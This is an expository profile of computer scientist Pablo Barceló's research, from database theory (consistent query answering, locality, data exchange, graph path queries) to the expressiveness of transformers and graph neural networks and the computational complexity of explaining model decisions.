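# Pablo Barceló: from database theory and logic to the foundations of machine learning

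## Databases and logic in Santiago and Toronto, to 2018

Pablo Barceló is a Chilean computer scientist who works on database theory and logic in computer science. Since the late 2010s he has applied the same mathematics to neural networks. He has been a full professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (PUC), in Santiago, since 2019. Before that he spent twelve years at the Universidad de Chile, also in Santiago, where he mostly studied what query languages can express and how much computing time it takes to answer queries.

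A query is a question to a database, written in a formal language. A program computes the answer from the stored data. Most query languages build on first-order logic, which uses "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists" to make statements about the elements of a structure such as a graph or a database. For example, "Which employees have no manager?" becomes the formula "x is an employee, and there exists no y such that y manages x", and the answer is every value of x that makes the formula true. A formula without an open variable like x is called a sentence, and it is either true or false of the whole database.

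The expressive power of a language is the set of properties it can represent. Computational complexity describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists. Queries in more expressive languages tend to need more time or memory to evaluate, and much of database theory consists of finding out where the complexity increases.

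### Inconsistent databases

Barceló took a master's degree in computer science and electrical engineering at PUC, according to Apablaza's article *Nuevos Profesores titulares de la FCFM* in the magazine of the Universidad de Chile's engineering faculty. He wrote his first papers, from 2002 and 2003, with Leopoldo Bertossi, on databases whose data violate their rules. Suppose that a company allows one salary per employee, but its table holds two for Ana, 900 and 1,000, and one for Luis. In 1999 Marcelo Arenas, Bertossi and Jan Chomicki had proposed leaving such data unchanged and trusting only the answers that hold in every "repair", meaning every database that satisfies the rules and differs minimally from the actual one. This table has two repairs, one for each of Ana's salaries. Luis's salary is the same in both, and Ana has a salary in both, so those answers can be trusted, but neither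 of her two figures can.

The difficulty is that a hundred independent conflicts of this kind produce 2¹⁰⁰ repairs. Barceló and Bertossi wrote logic programs whose models correspond to the repairs, so that a general-purpose solver could search through them. They described this work at length in a 2003 book chapter with Loreto Bravo. Researchers on the problem were still citing the chapter in 2021, for instance in *Second-Order Specifications and Quantifier Elimination for Consistent Query Answering in Databases*.

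### Locality

Barceló did his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Leonid Libkin. He completed it in 2006 with the thesis "Game-Based Notions of Locality and Their Applications in Data Exchange", according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Pablo Barceló*. Arenas, another PUC graduate, was also at Toronto and finished his doctorate in 2005, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The thesis topic dates back to at least June 2003, when Arenas, Barceló and Libkin (2003) gave a short presentation on it, *Game-based Notions of Locality*, at a logic conference in Ottawa.

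Locality limits what first-order logic can express. For example, a ring of 20 nodes, each with an edge to its two neighbours, has the same small neighbourhoods as two separate rings of 10. In either graph, the nodes within three steps of any given node form a row of seven with that node in the middle, and each graph has 20 such neighbourhoods. Every first-order sentence has a fixed radius, which depends on how deeply it nests "for all" and "there exists". By a theorem that goes back to William Hanf, the sentence has the same truth value in any two graphs whose neighbourhoods of that radius match in kind and number. A sentence of radius three is therefore true of both graphs or false of both, although the ring of 20 is connected and the pair of rings is not.

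A sentence with a larger radius d may well tell these particular graphs apart, but it will fail to distinguish a ring of 4d + 4 nodes from two rings of 2d + 2 nodes each. Since the same sentence must work for every graph, no first-order sentence defines connectedness.

Haim Gaifman's version applies to formulas with an open variable. Each formula has a radius d such that, if the neighbourhoods of two elements a and b are isomorphic out to distance d, the formula holds for both or for neither. Two neighbourhoods are isomorphic if some one-to-one match between them preserves every relation. Arenas, Barceló and Libkin objected in 2004 that most logics with this property cannot express isomorphism, and that the condition is therefore stricter than necessary. They asked what happens if two neighbourhoods count as alike whenever no formula of the logic, up to some nesting depth, separates them.

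Logicians check that kind of likeness with a game. One player picks an element in one structure, and the other answers with an element in the other structure. If the second player can keep the picks matching for k rounds, no first-order formula of nesting depth k distinguishes the two structures. Game-based locality, named after this game, applies in some cases where the older notion, based on isomorphism, does not. But it has to be proved separately for each logic, because a weaker logic does not always inherit it from a stronger one, whereas isomorphism-based locality is always inherited.

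### Data exchange

The application in the thesis title is moving data from one database design, the source, to another, the target, under rules that relate the two. In slides on the subject, Arenas and colleagues use a source with one table, Employee, and a target with one table, Dept, that pairs employees with departments. The only rule is that every employee in the source must have a department in the target, but it doesn't specify which. If the source lists Peter, the target could pair him with department 1, with both departments 1 and 2, or with a placeholder for an unknown department.

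There are infinitely many legitimate targets. As with repairs, the usual convention is to return only the certain answers to a query, which are those that hold in every legitimate target. Peter is a certain answer to "who has a department?", but "which department is Peter in?" has no certain answer.

A real system stores a single target, and the goal is to run a rewritten first-order query on that target and get exactly the certain answers. Ronald Fagin, of IBM, and colleagues had already identified a good target to store, the canonical universal solution, which adds a fresh placeholder for each unknown value and nothing the rules do not require. It can be mapped into every other legitimate target by a homomorphism, a map that sends related elements to related elements. Fagin's group had shown that rewriting over this solution always works for conjunctive queries, which ask for values satisfying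 several conditions joined by "and". It does not work for some queries with an added inequality, and the open question was whether a better target would help.

In *Locally Consistent Transformations and Query Answering in Data Exchange*, Arenas, Barceló, Fagin and Libkin (2004) proved, for a broad class of transformations, a limit on which queries can be answered by a first-order rewriting over the target. They first showed that the standard ways of building a target preserve neighbourhoods, so elements with similar surroundings in the source, out to a large enough distance, have similar surroundings in the target. First-order queries on the target are local, meaning that they cannot distinguish elements whose surroundings are similar enough. So if a query has such a rewriting, its certain answers, which are those that hold in every valid target, cannot separate two source elements whose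 surroundings are isomorphic.

Their counterexample again uses two rings. The source is a directed graph in which some nodes are marked, and the rules copy its edges and marks into the target. The query returns the marked nodes, unless some edge leads from a marked node to an unmarked one, in which case it returns every node. A valid target may contain extra marks, but if it has no edge from a marked node to an unmarked one, every node reachable from an originally marked node must be marked. The certain answers are therefore exactly the nodes reachable from a marked node in the source. For any distance d, the source can be two cycles of length 2d + 2 with a single marked node c. Node a lies directly opposite c on the same cycle, and node b lies on the other cycle. The surroundings of a and b are identical out to distance d, because c is d + 1 steps from a. But a is a certain answer and b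 is not, so no first-order rewriting exists.

The game-based notion is useful in the first step. If every rule starts from a single row of one source table, neighbourhoods that are isomorphic in the source stay isomorphic in the target. This can fail when rules combine several source tables. Arenas and colleagues replaced isomorphism with logical equivalence and recovered preservation for every set of source-to-target rules. The non-rewritability result also holds if the query language includes the grouping and totals of SQL, the standard commercial query language. The method is weaker when the target has its own constraints, because even one can break the preservation of neighbourhoods.

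Barceló continued to work on data exchange for another decade. With Arenas and Juan Reutter, then at PUC, he looked for query languages that allow some negation but whose certain answers can still be computed in polynomial time. They note in *Query Languages for Data Exchange* that unrestricted negation makes the problem intractable. He also wrote two books on data exchange with Arenas, Libkin and Filip Murlak, *Relational and XML Data Exchange* (2010) and *Foundations of Data Exchange* (2014).

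### Paths in graph databases

Barceló joined the Universidad de Chile in 2007. Much of his work in its computer science department concerned graph databases, which store data as nodes with labelled edges between them. Users often care more about paths than single edges. The classic tool for finding paths is the regular path query, which Alberto Mendelzon and Peter Wood studied in the 1990s. The user writes a pattern of labels, such as (friend)* for a chain of "friend" edges of any length, and gets all pairs of nodes connected by a matching path. Even this pattern expresses reachability, which first-order logic cannot express because it is local. Conjunctive regular path queries join several patterns with "and".

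*Expressive Languages for Path Queries over Graph-Structured Data* (2010), by Barceló, Carlos Hurtado, Libkin and Wood, starts from what these queries cannot do. In one example, a graph's edges record who advised whom. The older language can find a common academic ancestor of two scientists, but not pairs of scientists whose paths to the logician Alfred Tarski have the same length, because each pattern tests one path on its own. It also cannot return the paths themselves.

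Their extension allows conditions on several paths at once. It pads the shorter paths' label sequences with a blank symbol and feeds all the sequences in parallel, one position at a time, to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once. To test for equal length, the automaton rejects if it reads a blank. To test whether one sequence begins another, it checks that their letters match until the first sequence ends. An automaton can also check whether the edit distance between two sequences, a measure biologists use to compare them, is within a fixed bound. It cannot check whether one sequence is a scattered subsequence of another, because the positions to compare can be arbitrarily far apart. Barceló, Diego Figueira and Libkin studied such richer relations in 2012.

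Whether the extension makes queries harder to evaluate depends on how one measures difficulty. Barceló and colleagues showed that when the query is fixed and only the graph grows, evaluation stays in the same complexity class as before, well inside P. If the query counts as part of the input, the problem moves from NP-complete to complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, as it is for full first-order queries. If the conditions compare only the lengths of paths, as in the Tarski question, it drops back to NP. The extension also makes queries harder to optimise, because no algorithm can decide in general whether the answers to one extended query always include those to another, a problem that is decidable for the older language.

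Barceló and colleagues, including Anthony Lin, then at Oxford, returned to the same extended language in the 2012 journal version. With Libkin and Reutter, Barceló also studied queries over graph patterns, which are graphs with some unknown nodes or labels. The meaning of a query is again defined by its certain answers. The later papers are more practical. In 2017 he wrote a survey of graph query languages with Renzo Angles, Arenas, Aidan Hogan, Reutter and Domagoj Vrgoč, and in 2018 he co-authored G-CORE, a design proposal for future graph query languages.

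### Cheaper queries that give no wrong answers

Evaluating a conjunctive query means finding a homomorphism from the query to the database, which is an assignment of stored values to variables that turns every condition into a row. The problem is NP-complete if the query is part of the input, and the general time bound has the size of the query in the exponent. For a million rows and a query of size ten, that is 10⁶⁰ steps, ignoring constants. Acyclic queries can be evaluated much faster. Their conditions form a tree, which an algorithm can work through, discarding rows that have no match, in time proportional to the size of the database times the size of the query. For the same example, that is about ten million steps.

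Barceló, Libkin and Romero (2012), in *Efficient Approximations of Conjunctive Queries*, therefore proposed replacing a query that is slow to evaluate with an acyclic query as close to it as possible. They defined an approximation of a query Q as an acyclic query Q′ that may miss correct answers but never returns a wrong one, and such that no other acyclic query lies strictly between Q′ and Q. Miguel Romero was Barceló's student for both a master's degree (2012) and a doctorate (2016).

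One of their examples uses a table R with three columns. The costly query asks whether there are rows

R(x, u, y), R(y, v, z), R(z, w, x),

a triangle with corners x, y and z, in which the middle entries are free. An acyclic approximation is

R(x, u, y), R(y, v, u), R(u, z, x).

The new query requires the third corner of the triangle to equal u, the middle entry of the first row, and reuses the name z for the free entry in the last row. Any database that satisfies the new query also satisfies the old one, so a "yes" is always right. The new query is a tree because the first row contains every variable that the rows share, and the other two rows attach to it. The answer is wrongly "no" when a database has triangles but none whose third corner equals that middle entry.

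Barceló and colleagues proved that such approximations always exist within the class of acyclic queries and within the wider standard classes of queries that can be evaluated efficiently. The approximations are at most polynomially larger than the original, and an algorithm finds one in time exponential in the size of the query. Exponential time is less of a problem here because queries are short and the search does not use the data. In slides from the same year, they point out that one can reuse the approximation each time the database changes. They also describe queries whose size grows in proportion to n but which have at least 2ⁿ non-equivalent approximations, so in general a query has no single best approximation.

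An approximation may exist without being useful, though. For the same triangle query over an ordinary two-column table of edges, E(x, y), E(y, z), E(z, x), the only acyclic approximation is E(x, x), which checks whether some node has an edge to itself. In a network without such loops, the answer is always "no", however many triangles there are. The same is true of every yes-or-no query on graphs whose own graph is not bipartite, meaning that its variables cannot be split into two groups with every edge running between the groups. The theory guarantees that no acyclic query without false answers does better, but it does not quantify how many correct answers the approximation misses.

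Barceló and Romero worked with Thomas Zeume on approximations that instead return every correct answer along with some wrong ones, in *A More General Theory of Static Approximations for Conjunctive Queries* (2019). With Moshe Vardi, they studied cyclic queries that are equivalent to acyclic ones and so can be replaced without changing the answers. In 2016, Barceló, Georg Gottlob and Andreas Pieris studied when known constraints on the data make such an equivalence possible. In 2017, Barceló and Romero studied how hard it is to recover a query from examples of its answers.

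### Full professor

By then Barceló belonged to a recognisable local school. "The Chilean Database Group", a 2013 article listed in dblp's bibliography *Pablo Barceló*, has seven authors, including Arenas, Bravo, Reutter and Jorge Pérez. Barceló, Pérez and Reutter had just extended data exchange to graph databases.

In 2018 the Universidad de Chile promoted him and three other members of the engineering faculty to full professor, Apablaza reports. ANID's profile *Pablo Barceló*, in the researcher register of Chile's national research agency, lists him as full professor at the university from 2007 to 2019. The register probably applies his last rank to the entire period, so the faculty's date for the promotion is more reliable. In 2018 he also became alternate director of the new Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD).

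He told Apablaza then that he liked the field because it connects theory and practice. He placed himself on the theoretical side, but said that a paper must keep a real problem in mind to get into the leading conferences and journals, where reviewers look closely at the motivation, how realistic the models are and how the results could be applied. The papers fit this remark, which reflects reviewers' demands as much as his own taste. The one on paths opens with the semantic web and biological sequences, the one on data exchange opens with companies that must share data without sharing a format, and both then proceed to theorems. He added that nearly every science now has trouble obtaining and processing data, so database researchers have to consider problems from other people's perspectives. Apablaza's summary of his interests that year already includes learning, along with privacy, verification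 and uncertainty.

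## The turn to neural networks, 2017 to 2020

Barceló's first papers on learning from examples were still about databases. He published his first theorem about neural networks in 2019 and a second, on networks that process graphs, in 2020.

### Finding a query from examples

In reverse engineering, the user marks some elements of a database as positive examples and others as negative ones, and an algorithm looks for a query that returns all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Barceló and Romero (2016) studied why this search takes so much computation. They presented their paper, *The Complexity of Reverse Engineering Problems for Conjunctive Queries*, at a conference in 2017.

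Suppose a database has one table, listing who manages whom. Ana manages Rosa, and Luis manages Juan. Ana and Luis are positive examples, and Eva is a negative one. If Eva manages nobody, the query "x manages someone" separates them. If Eva also manages somebody, and the table holds nothing else, no conjunctive query separates them.

The general test multiplies the database by itself, with one copy for each positive example. The product's elements are combinations such as (Ana, Luis), which manages (Rosa, Juan) because Ana manages Rosa and Luis manages Juan. Read as a query, the product describes everything the positive examples have in common. If (Ana, Luis) occurs in the product at all, a separating query exists exactly when no homomorphism from the product to the database sends (Ana, Luis) to a negative example.

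With a table of 1,000 rows and ten positive examples, the product has 10³⁰ rows, and the search for a homomorphism out of it adds a second exponential. Other researchers had already shown that the problem is complete for coNEXPTIME, the class in which an exponential-time algorithm can check a proof that the answer is "no". Barceló and Romero relaxed the two sources of difficulty one at a time. First, they replaced the homomorphism search with a game in which the players can keep only k elements marked at a time, a relative of the games in Barceló's thesis. This version takes exponential time and finds a query exactly when there is one of treewidth below k. Treewidth measures how far a query is from being a tree. They also compared each positive example with each negative one, without building the product. That test finds unions of conjunctive queries, which are conjunctive queries joined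 by "or". It is coNP-complete, which means that finding its "no" answers is as hard as solving NP-complete problems. With both relaxations, the test takes polynomial time.

This is already a learning problem. The marked elements are training data, the query language is the set of hypotheses, and a limit on treewidth keeps the hypotheses simple. But the query may not classify new data correctly. A union can contain a separate query for each positive example, so it may fit the data without capturing anything the examples share, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. According to *Logical Separability of Labeled Data Examples under Ontologies* (2020), unions are so permissive that they can separate any examples that full first-order logic can, even when background rules supplement the data.

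In *Regularizing Conjunctive Features for Classification* (2019), Barceló, Baumgartner and colleagues moved closer to ordinary machine learning by using conjunctive queries as yes-or-no features for a linear classifier. The classifier adds up the weights of the queries an entity satisfies and compares the total with a threshold. For example, no conjunctive query defines the people who manage someone but have no manager, because such queries cannot express negation. A linear classifier can identify these people with two queries, "x manages someone" with weight 1 and "someone manages x" with weight −1, if it accepts only totals above 0.

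In machine learning, "regularizing" a model means keeping it simple so that it does not overfit. Here it means limiting the number of queries, the number of joins in each, or their generalized hypertreewidth, another measure of how far a query is from being acyclic. In some versions of the problem, the classifier may misclassify a fixed fraction of the examples. If the hypertreewidth is bounded, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether separating queries exist. The queries may be too large to write down, but the algorithm can classify new entities without generating them.

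### The transformer as a Turing machine

Barceló's first paper on neural networks appeared the same year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) asked in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* whether a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can carry out any algorithm. All three were then in the computer science department of the Universidad de Chile, and Jorge Pérez, the first author, had already published with Barceló.

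A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that hold one symbol each, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite set of states. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves one cell left or right. A class of neural networks is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some network in the class accepts exactly the same input strings.

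In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had proved this for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Their networks store the machine's memory in the digits of a few numbers. A transformer uses attention instead of carrying such a memory from one symbol to the next. Each position compares one of its vectors with a vector at every other position, turns the scores into weights, and receives a weighted average of what those positions hold. The proof for transformers uses hard attention, in which only the highest-scoring positions count.

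The order of the symbols has no effect on such an average, so a transformer needs a positional encoding, a vector that represents each symbol's position. Pérez and colleagues showed that without one, a transformer cannot distinguish two strings that contain the same symbols in the same proportions, such as aabb and aaabbb, and so cannot determine whether the number of a's is even. Even without the encoding, it can check whether a string has more a's than b's.

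With positional encodings, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. Its encoder processes the input string, and its decoder then generates one vector for each step of the machine, containing the state and the symbol under the head. It computes the next vector in three layers:

1. The first layer applies the machine's table. This gives the next state, the symbol to write and the move, +1 for right or −1 for left.
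2. The second layer locates the head. The number of the head's cell is the sum of all the moves so far, and attention with equal weights gives that sum divided by the number of steps.
3. The third layer finds the last step at which the head was over the same cell, and copies the symbol that the machine wrote then. If there was no such step, the symbol is a blank.

The network works out the contents of the one tape cell it needs from the history of the computation, without storing the tape. If the head returns to cell 4 at step 12 and was last there at step 6, the third layer attends to step 6. The machine first reads through its whole input once while the decoder copies the symbols from the encoder, so the input is also part of the history.

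Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*, the journal version, gave the full construction. For the third layer, suppose that the decoder has t vectors so far, that the head was over cell cₙ at the nth of them, and that it is now moving to cell c. The nth vector then gets the score

−| (c − cₙ)/(t·n) + 1/(3t²n²) |.

If cₙ equals c, the first fraction is zero, and the second is closest to zero for the largest n, so the most recent visit to the cell gets the highest score. If the head has never visited the cell, the latest vector gets the highest score. Because the head moves at every step, that vector cannot represent a visit to the same cell, so the network can detect this case and supply a blank. The positional encoding contains n, 1/n and 1/n² to make this calculation possible.

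The network has one encoder layer and three decoder layers for any machine. Its vectors have 2q + 4s + 11 entries for a machine with q states and s symbols, or 47 entries for ten states and four symbols. The size does not depend on the length of the input or the computation.

The proof relies on assumptions that do not all hold for the transformers people use. It assumes hard attention, whereas trained models use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. It also uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Real transformers have these, but the group did not know whether they are essential to the proof. The most serious assumption is that the network computes with rational numbers of unlimited precision, while real hardware uses a fixed number of bits.

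Pérez and colleagues showed that the theorem fails without unlimited precision. A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many positional encodings. Each pair of a symbol and an encoding behaves like one symbol of a larger alphabet, and the network again cannot distinguish strings with the same proportions of these symbols. The precision can grow slowly, though, since by their count log T bits are enough to simulate T steps, or about 20 bits for a million steps.

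The older proofs for recurrent networks also assume unbounded precision, which *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) describes as impractical and biologically implausible. The paper replaces it with a memory that grows by adding neurons of fixed precision, which lets a network of 54 neurons simulate a universal Turing machine.

The theorem also does not cover training. Pérez and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and they cite evidence that trained transformers perform poorly on inputs longer than those in their training data. They proved that, under their assumptions, the architecture can run any algorithm if given suitable weights. In the 2019 paper, they also proved this for the Neural GPU, an architecture that updates each cell in a grid using its neighbours, by showing that it can simulate a recurrent network. They left that result out of the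 journal version.

### What graph neural networks can express

The next paper was closer to Barceló's work on logic. In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues asked which first-order formulas a graph neural network can compute. By then Barceló had moved to PUC, where his co-author Juan Reutter also worked. Mikaël Monet was at the IMFD, Egor Kostylev at Oxford, and Pérez and Juan-Pablo Silva at the Universidad de Chile. The paper does not list each author's contribution. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) cites later papers, co-authored by Kostylev, that relate such networks to Datalog, a query language with recursion.

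In a graph neural network, every node v starts with a vector that describes it, for instance its colour. In each layer, the node combines its own vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors. In the simplest version the summary is a sum, and the rule is

new xᵥ = f( xᵥC + (sum of xᵤ over all neighbours u of v)·A + b ),

where the matrices C and A and the vector b hold the weights, and f is a fixed non-linear function. After the last layer, the network classifies each node as true or false from its final vector.

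The Weisfeiler-Leman test, from 1968, works in almost the same way. It repeatedly recolours each node based on its old colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. Two groups, led by Christopher Morris and Keyulu Xu, had shown in 2019 that if the test gives two nodes the same colour in every round, no graph neural network of this kind can tell them apart.

A ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles show how restrictive this is. If all the nodes start out the same colour, every node in both graphs has two neighbours of that colour, so the test never gives them different colours. No network can then compute "x lies on a triangle", although a first-order formula with three variables expresses it. First-order logic is local, but its formulas can still express whether two neighbours of a node are connected to each other, while the network only receives the sum of the neighbours'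 vectors.

Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman had already proved in 1992 that the test gives two nodes of a graph the same colours exactly when the nodes satisfy the same formulas of a logic called FOC2. This is first-order logic with only two variables, but with counting, as in "there are at least five nodes y such that". Graph neural networks can't compute every FOC2 formula, despite this correspondence between the test and the logic.

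Barceló and colleagues gave a simple counterexample, "x is red, and there is a green node somewhere in the graph". In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, turning the last node green makes the formula true of the first. But in a network with L layers, information travels only one edge per layer, so the change never reaches the first node. The network gives that node the same answer in both cases, and one of the answers is wrong. This does not contradict the 1992 theorem, which compares nodes within one graph. The presence of a green node cannot distinguish two nodes in the same graph, but a classifier has to be right in every graph.

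Their main theorem is that a plain graph neural network can compute a first-order formula if and only if the formula is equivalent to one in graded modal logic. Formulas in this logic start from node colours and combine them with "not", "and" and "at least N neighbours of x satisfy φ". They can refer to another node only through an edge from the current one. The same logic, under the name ALCQ, underlies much of the work on ontologies, including the web standard OWL 2.

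To show that networks can compute all these formulas, the paper turns each one into weights. Take "x is red and has at least two blue neighbours". The node's vector has one entry for each part of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and f cuts off every value below 0 or above 1. The entries r for "red" and b for "blue" stay the same from layer to layer. The other two entries follow the rules

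m = f( sum of b over the neighbours − 1 ),
a = f( r + m − 1 ).

A red node with three blue neighbours gets m = f(3 − 1) = 1 in the first layer and a = f(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 in the second, so the network classifies it as true. With only one blue neighbour, m = f(0) = 0, and a stays at 0. The rule for "not" is f(1 − value). Every layer uses the same weights, and the number of layers depends only on the formula.

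The converse, that networks can compute no other first-order formula, relies on a result that Martin Otto circulated in 2019. Unfolding a graph from a node gives the tree of all walks that start there. The ring of six and the triangles give the same tree, in which every node has two children. Otto's result implies that any first-order formula outside graded modal logic is true of some node and false of another with an identical tree. Nodes with identical trees get the same colour in the test, so the network gives the same answer for both. This part of the theorem holds whatever functions the network uses to summarise and combine vectors.

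The theorem covers only first-order properties, and a plain network can compute some others, such as "x has more red neighbours than blue ones". *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024) extended the approach beyond first-order logic and to directed graphs. The theorem also requires a single network to be correct on graphs of every size. Several related results allow a different network for each size, as Martin Grohe points out in his survey *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021).

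### Global readouts and the experiments

Barceló and colleagues also showed that networks can compute every FOC2 formula if they have a global readout, which gives every node the sum of the vectors of all nodes in the graph at each layer. To check whether at least one node that is not a neighbour of x satisfies φ, for example, the network counts the nodes that satisfy φ in the whole graph and subtracts the number among x's neighbours. The paper left open whether networks with readouts can also compute any first-order formulas outside FOC2. These networks still cannot compute "x lies on a triangle", because the sum over all six nodes is the same for the ring and for the two triangles.

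In theory, a single readout after the last layer is enough. The proof encodes each node's whole surroundings as one number, a product of primes, and the final step decodes all these numbers to evaluate the formula. The group did not claim that such a network would be practical.

They then tested whether networks learn in training what the theorems prove they can compute. They trained networks on 5,000 artificial graphs of 50 to 100 nodes and tested them on 500 graphs of similar size and 500 larger ones. The first task was "x is red, and there is a blue node somewhere". A network with a single layer and a readout classified every node correctly. Plain networks with seven layers reached 89% on chains of nodes and about 96% on random graphs, where distances are shorter. The formula was true of only about a fifth of the nodes, so a network that always answered "false" would have scored about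 80%.

The second task used three nested formulas. The first is true of x if the number of blue nodes not connected to x lies in a given range. The second formula counts the nodes that satisfy the first, and the third counts those that satisfy the second. About half the nodes satisfied each formula. The table shows the share of nodes classified correctly on test graphs of similar size and on larger ones.

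| Network | First formula | Second formula | Third formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83% / 67% | 70% / 67% | 64% / 63% |
| Two layers, one final readout | 100% / 100% | 86% / 69% | 78% / 77% |
| Three layers, readout in each | 100% / 100% | 90% / 84% | 80% / 75% |

The networks with readouts did better throughout these tests, as the theory suggests. A network with enough readouts can compute the third formula exactly, but training did not produce one that did. The advantage disappeared on real data, a benchmark of protein interactions, where the plain networks had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.5 out of 100 and the networks with readouts had 95.4. Barceló and colleagues suggest that common benchmarks may be unsuited to testing more advanced networks. The result is equally compatible with a simpler explanation, that the task does not require information from distant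 parts of the graph.

### Why he changed subject

Barceló has not explained in any known interview or essay why he took up neural networks. The papers give reasons only for their particular questions. The paper on transformers cites the growing interest in networks that learn algorithms from examples. The paper on graph networks notes that they work well in practice but that their theory is poorly understood. It adds that once two kinds of network match two logics, all known results comparing those logics also apply to the networks.

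Barceló's relevant experience is easier to document, though it is an inference that this experience drew him to the subject. The argument with the chain of red nodes is a locality argument like those in his thesis. Otto's result is about bisimulation, a notion of likeness for modal logics that logicians also check with a game, and Barceló had co-authored "Bisimulations on Data Graphs" in 2018. He was also writing about queries over ontologies with Carsten Lutz and Andreas Pieris, so he knew the field in which ALCQ is a standard language. Pérez and Reutter came from the same Chilean database group, which suggests that the change was partly collective.

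ML Anthology's *Barceló, Pablo*, a bibliography of machine-learning and AI papers, lists 21 publications up to 2025, 19 of them from 2019 or later. Barceló continued to publish at database conferences throughout 2019 and 2020, and he also presented the new results to database researchers as part of their field. *The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks as a Query Language* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) describes the node-classifying formulas as queries. The article appeared in SIGMOD Record's "Database Principles" column, which Barceló had edited until 2014.

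The paper on graph networks ends with a plan to extract logical formulas from trained networks as possible explanations of what they compute. Barceló and colleagues' slides on the paper list one item of future work, "Explainability".

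## The cost of explaining a model and the limits of transformers, since 2020

Barceló took up explainability later in 2020. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked how much computation it takes to explain one decision of a trained model. Decision trees and linear models have a reputation for being easier to interpret than neural networks, and they made that claim precise enough to prove or refute. For a given question about a decision, they count one type of model as more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first type is in a lower complexity class.

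Mikaël Monet and Jorge Pérez had worked on the paper about graph neural networks. The fourth author, Bernardo Subercaseaux, was then at the Universidad de Chile and had moved to Carnegie Mellon University by 2021. He has co-written most of Barceló's later papers on explanation.

### Three questions about one decision

Suppose a bank's model uses three yes-or-no features: whether an applicant owns a house, has repaid an earlier loan, and has a stable job. It grants a loan to anyone who has a stable job and at least one of the other two. Eva has none of the three, so the model rejects her.

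The first question is how few features would have to change to reverse the decision. For Eva the answer is two, since getting a job would not be enough unless she also had a house.

The second is to find the smallest sufficient reason, where a sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the decision whatever the other features are. "No job" is a sufficient reason for Eva's rejection. "No house and no earlier loan" is another, and neither half is sufficient alone, but it is not the smallest. Size matters because the complete input is always a sufficient reason but is useless as an explanation.

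The third question is how many ways of completing a partial input lead to a given outcome. If the bank knows only that an applicant has a job, there are four possible completions, and the model accepts three of them. The applicant therefore has a 75% chance of a loan if the two unknown features are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

### What the answers cost

Barceló and his co-authors compared three types of model. A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, and no feature twice on the same path; decision trees are a special case. A perceptron is a linear classifier that applies weights directly to the features. A multilayer network has several layers of similar units, as in ordinary deep learning.

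The bank's rule fits a perceptron with weight 1 for the house, 1 for the earlier loan and 2 for the job, and a threshold of 3. The first two questions can then be answered by taking the features in order of weight. Giving Eva a job brings her total to 2, and adding a house brings it to 3, so two changes are enough. Finding the sufficient reason starts with holding the heaviest feature, the job, fixed. Without a job, the other two features add up to at most 2, so "no job" is a sufficient reason by itself.

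A decision tree for the same rule could test the job first, then the house, then the earlier loan. The algorithm for finding the fewest changes starts at the last test and works upwards. At the last test, one change turns Eva's "no" into a "yes". The minimum is also one at the house test, but two at the job test, because she needs the job as well. A similar upward pass counts completions. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder. Barceló and colleagues proved this problem NP-complete even for decision trees, by encoding a known NP-complete graph problem in it.

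The results also involve the complexity classes Σ₂ᵖ and #P. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP algorithm could solve with access to an oracle that answers any NP question in a single step. #P contains counting problems, such as counting the assignments of "true" and "false" that satisfy a formula. Most researchers expect Σ₂ᵖ to be harder than NP, and #P to be harder still. The class coNP contains the problems in NP with their "yes" and "no" answers exchanged.

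| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Multilayer networks are hard to explain because they can represent any logical formula, using units for "and" and "not" much like those in the graph networks. Questions that are hard to answer about formulas are therefore also hard to answer about these networks. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, at the level of Σ₂ᵖ, because an algorithm has to guess a set of features and then check it, and the check alone is coNP-complete.

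So the reputation holds on every question when trees are compared with networks, and on every question except counting when perceptrons are. Perceptrons and networks tie on counting, but the tie is partly technical. An algorithm can count a perceptron's completions in polynomial time if the weights are small whole numbers, and can approximate the number efficiently for any weights. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for multilayer networks. Neither trees nor perceptrons are better overall.

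These classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs need only a few layers. The paper therefore uses parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the input as a small number k and classifies problems by whether k appears in the exponent of the input size in the running time, as the size of the query does in the general time bound for conjunctive queries. On this finer scale, finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The general version compares networks with 9t + 27 layers to networks with 3t + 3. The result relies on an unproved assumption about the finer classes, covers only networks whose weights have few digits, and does not show whether the problem is harder for 7 layers than for 6.

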